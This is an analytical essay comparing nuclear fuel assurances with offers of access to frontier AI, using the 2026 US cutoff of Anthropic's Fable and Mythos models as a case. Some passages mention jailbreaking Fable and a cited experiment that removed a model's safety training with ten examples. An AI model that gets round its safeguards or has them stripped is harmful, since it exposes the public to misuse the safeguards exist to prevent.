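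- The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they agreed on "minimum guardrails", though the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

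The bargain closest to a fuel assurance would give a state access to AI in return for limits on its own AI development. It seems to exist only in academic proposals. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an international agency to monitor how states regulate the largest training runs. Only states that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another scheme, in which an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Both schemes ask states to accept oversight, a smaller concession than the UAE made when it renounced enrichment.

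### The cutoff of June 2026

Anthropic also sold Fable, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, to the general public. On 12 June, less than two weeks after Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

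This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable AI models), according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It also affected companies whose software sent requests to the models automatically.

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable (get round its safeguards). Anthropic answered that officials had described only a narrow technique, which had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government still had some reason to worry. In an official test, Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a general way round the safeguards eventually.

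After two weeks, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable returned 18 days after the order (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. Foreign governments do not appear to have had any say in these terms, and users in their countries waited longer than the first American users.

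Neither the partner countries nor the utilities that lost access to American enrichment in 1974 had done anything to provoke being cut off. But the utilities had not yet started using the fuel and had years to find another seller.

### One offer, five questions

Suppose the United States offers a middle-income state ten years of remote use of the best American models. In return, the state promises that nobody on its territory will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Belfield describes that figure as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, and in 2024 no known training run was that large.

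The AI company, the cloud company that runs the model, the American executive and Congress could each stop the service. A promise signed by the President would restrain the Commerce Department only while the President wanted it to. Congress could override it by passing a law, as it did with the promise of fuel to India in 1978, though the government needed no new law when it acted in June 2026.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies build frontier models together in a public-private project. An ally that helped pay for data centres in the United States would still be in much the same position as Iran at Eurodif, with a claim to money but no assurance of delivery. It would need a separate right to use the finished model, and preferably a copy.

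The grounds for stopping service are harder to limit for AI than for fuel. A uranium supplier can promise to withhold fuel only if the buyer breaks certain rules. An AI supplier may discover that the model itself is unsafe after millions of people have started using it, so it cannot responsibly promise never to withdraw it. But that exception could make the promise worthless if the supplier does not have to publish its evidence. The government's June letter contained no specific details.

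The United States would also judge whether its own grounds were good enough. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to follow a legal process "grounded in technical facts". American companies have had trouble even learning the rules. The White House runs a "trusted partner" programme for early access to new models, but nobody outside the administration seems to know how it chooses members, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

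Stricter admission rules could exclude the states that most need reassurance, as the fuel reserves' safeguards conditions would have excluded India and Brazil. Close allies would easily qualify as trusted partners, but they have less reason to fear a cutoff than states on poor terms with Washington, which would probably not qualify. Belfield's condition for importing chips could have the same effect if a state's rivals could delay its certification.

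### How long the state could manage

A reactor operator with two years of fuel in store can keep producing electricity for two years after a cutoff. Someone using a model remotely has no store at all, and the service can end within minutes. The damage depends on what else is available:

loss from a cutoff = (yearly value of the best model − yearly value of the substitute) × years without it + cost of switching

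Suppose the best model is worth $1 billion a year to the state. Besides the cost of switching, a year's cutoff costs $100 million if a substitute is worth 90 percent as much, and $500 million if it is worth only half as much. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives the "frontier premium". This gap limited the harm in June 2026, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. Switching can still be expensive for a state that has built a model into its tax or health systems, because it has to redirect and retest its software.

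The state could in principle store a model too. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on suitable chips. The file does not decay, but it becomes outdated as better models appear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead stayed the same, a copy of the best American model would match the best Chinese model after seven months. After two years, it would be two years behind the best American model and 17 months behind the best Chinese one.

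Developers also publish the weights of some models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download. Several of the best known, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese. If the best open-weight models were nine months behind the top American model, which is a plausible gap, a state's saved copy of that model would beat them for only nine months. After that, the state would do better to download a newer open-weight model for free.

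| | Right after a cutoff | After two years | What else the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of finished reactor fuel | Works normally | Runs out | Nothing |
| Remote use of a model | Stops | Still stopped | Another provider |
| Saved copy of the best model | Works normally | Works, but is 24 months behind | Its own chips |
| Open-weight models | Work, some months behind | Still some months behind, if developers keep publishing them | Its own chips |

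A saved model can still do everything it could on the day of the cutoff, which may be enough for years of translating documents or answering letters. It loses value fastest where the state faces opponents with newer models, above all in defending its computer networks, which was why many governments wanted Mythos.

Matching an old model's abilities also soon becomes cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford report that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. A state should therefore not pay much for a stored copy, but it might pay a good deal for the right to a new copy every few months.

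### What the state would give up

A middle-income state that promised not to train large models would give up little at first. Like the UAE when it renounced enrichment, it would mostly be renouncing something it could not soon do. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters, China has about 15 percent, and all other countries together have about a tenth, according to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars before long.

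Over ten years, though, the limit would come to allow more capable models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that any fixed limit soon becomes outdated, because better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance. Suppose the requirement falls by two thirds each year. After three years, 10²⁶ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ today. This favours the recipient, so the supplier will want the power to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular revision by an expert panel. If the supplier could revise the limit alone, the recipient would be accepting a clause like the one in India's 1966 contract, which bound India to later changes in American policy.

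Some losses would be permanent. Researchers who cannot train large models at home may emigrate, and the state would need years to assemble another team. A state that uses a foreign model also risks exposing its secrets, which is not a problem with fuel. Anthropic requires customers' data for Fable to be stored for 30 days. A supplier can learn what a ministry is working on from the questions it asks a model, and would keep that knowledge after the contract ended.

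The recipient state's bargaining position could also weaken while the promise was in force. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this problem for a different promise, in which a leading state agrees not to build technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, and the others let it continue with everything else. By the time an unforeseen danger appears, the other states are too far behind to do much about it.

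Possible remedies include contracts with providers in two countries, a notice period before any cutoff, a copy of the model held by the recipient, and a limit on training that lapses if access stops. Winter-Levy instead advises middle powers to seek leverage by making some part of the AI supply chain that the United States would not want to lose. India's spent fuel gave it similar leverage over the last shipments to Tarapur.

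### Where AI differs from reactor fuel

Once a state has downloaded an open-weight model, no supplier can take it back. Nuclear fuel is less secure because a reactor uses it up. But this protects the state only if it has the chips to run the model. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, only 30 of which have the processors that advanced AI needs. Smaller versions run on ordinary servers but are less capable.

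Suppliers can cut off chips more easily than uranium. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield considers this concentration an advantage because it makes rules easier to enforce, but it also means that a buyer may have no second supplier.

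Copying also reduces what the supplier gains from the bargain. A state's promise not to enrich uranium removes a danger, but a state that promises not to train large models can still download one and adapt it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This takes so little computing that any realistic limit on training would allow it. A supplier worried about misuse would therefore gain less from promising access to AI than a fuel supplier gains from promising fuel, and would have less reason to keep its promise.

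Private companies build the models and may set their own limits on how customers use them. Enrichment companies are often commercial too, but they rarely object to how a customer uses its electricity. Bove recounts that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". If the company can refuse its own government, Washington cannot safely promise that it will serve another government for every purpose. Washington can promise not to block the service, which is what most fuel assurances amount to.

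There is no agreed way to inspect compliance with a limit on AI training. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Belfield describes a proposed method in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. This could work for chips the auditor knows about, but it would not find a hidden data centre.

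The lack of inspection hurts an honest recipient as well as the supplier. A state with nuclear plants can point to a clean report from the IAEA when another government accuses it of cheating. No such report exists for AI, so a supplier could stop the service on suspicion alone, even if the recipient has kept its promise.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Writers on AI have compared it with nuclear technology for years. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They deal with the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules, but fuel supply is not among these headings. The closest proposals in the review are "Chips for Peace" and "NPT+". "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, would combine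 domestic regulation and shared benefits with limits on what non-participants can buy. "NPT+" would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, under common rules for its use.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private firms lead the work, progress is fast, and governments disagree about the danger. Even supporters of chip controls accept that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to find, and that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a model's weights.

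The disagreement about danger matters most for a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments would take the risk from AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, because leading figures from the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect. But their signatures do not commit their governments, and several works in Hatz's review find no consensus on AI like the one that followed Hiroshima.

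Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. This is fair, but Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the sample was bound to favour people who find the comparison helpful.

The critics' objections are strongest against copying the IAEA's inspections. They are weaker against comparing promises of nuclear fuel with promises of access to AI, because a government can block either uranium deliveries or access to a model with an export order, and a later government can go back on either promise.

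In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Boudreaux, one of the writers discussed in Hatz's review. Boudreaux expects rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead in the same way. If an offer of access to AI required middle-income states to limit training but not the United States or China, it would probably meet the objection that developing countries made to the fuel proposals of the 2000s.
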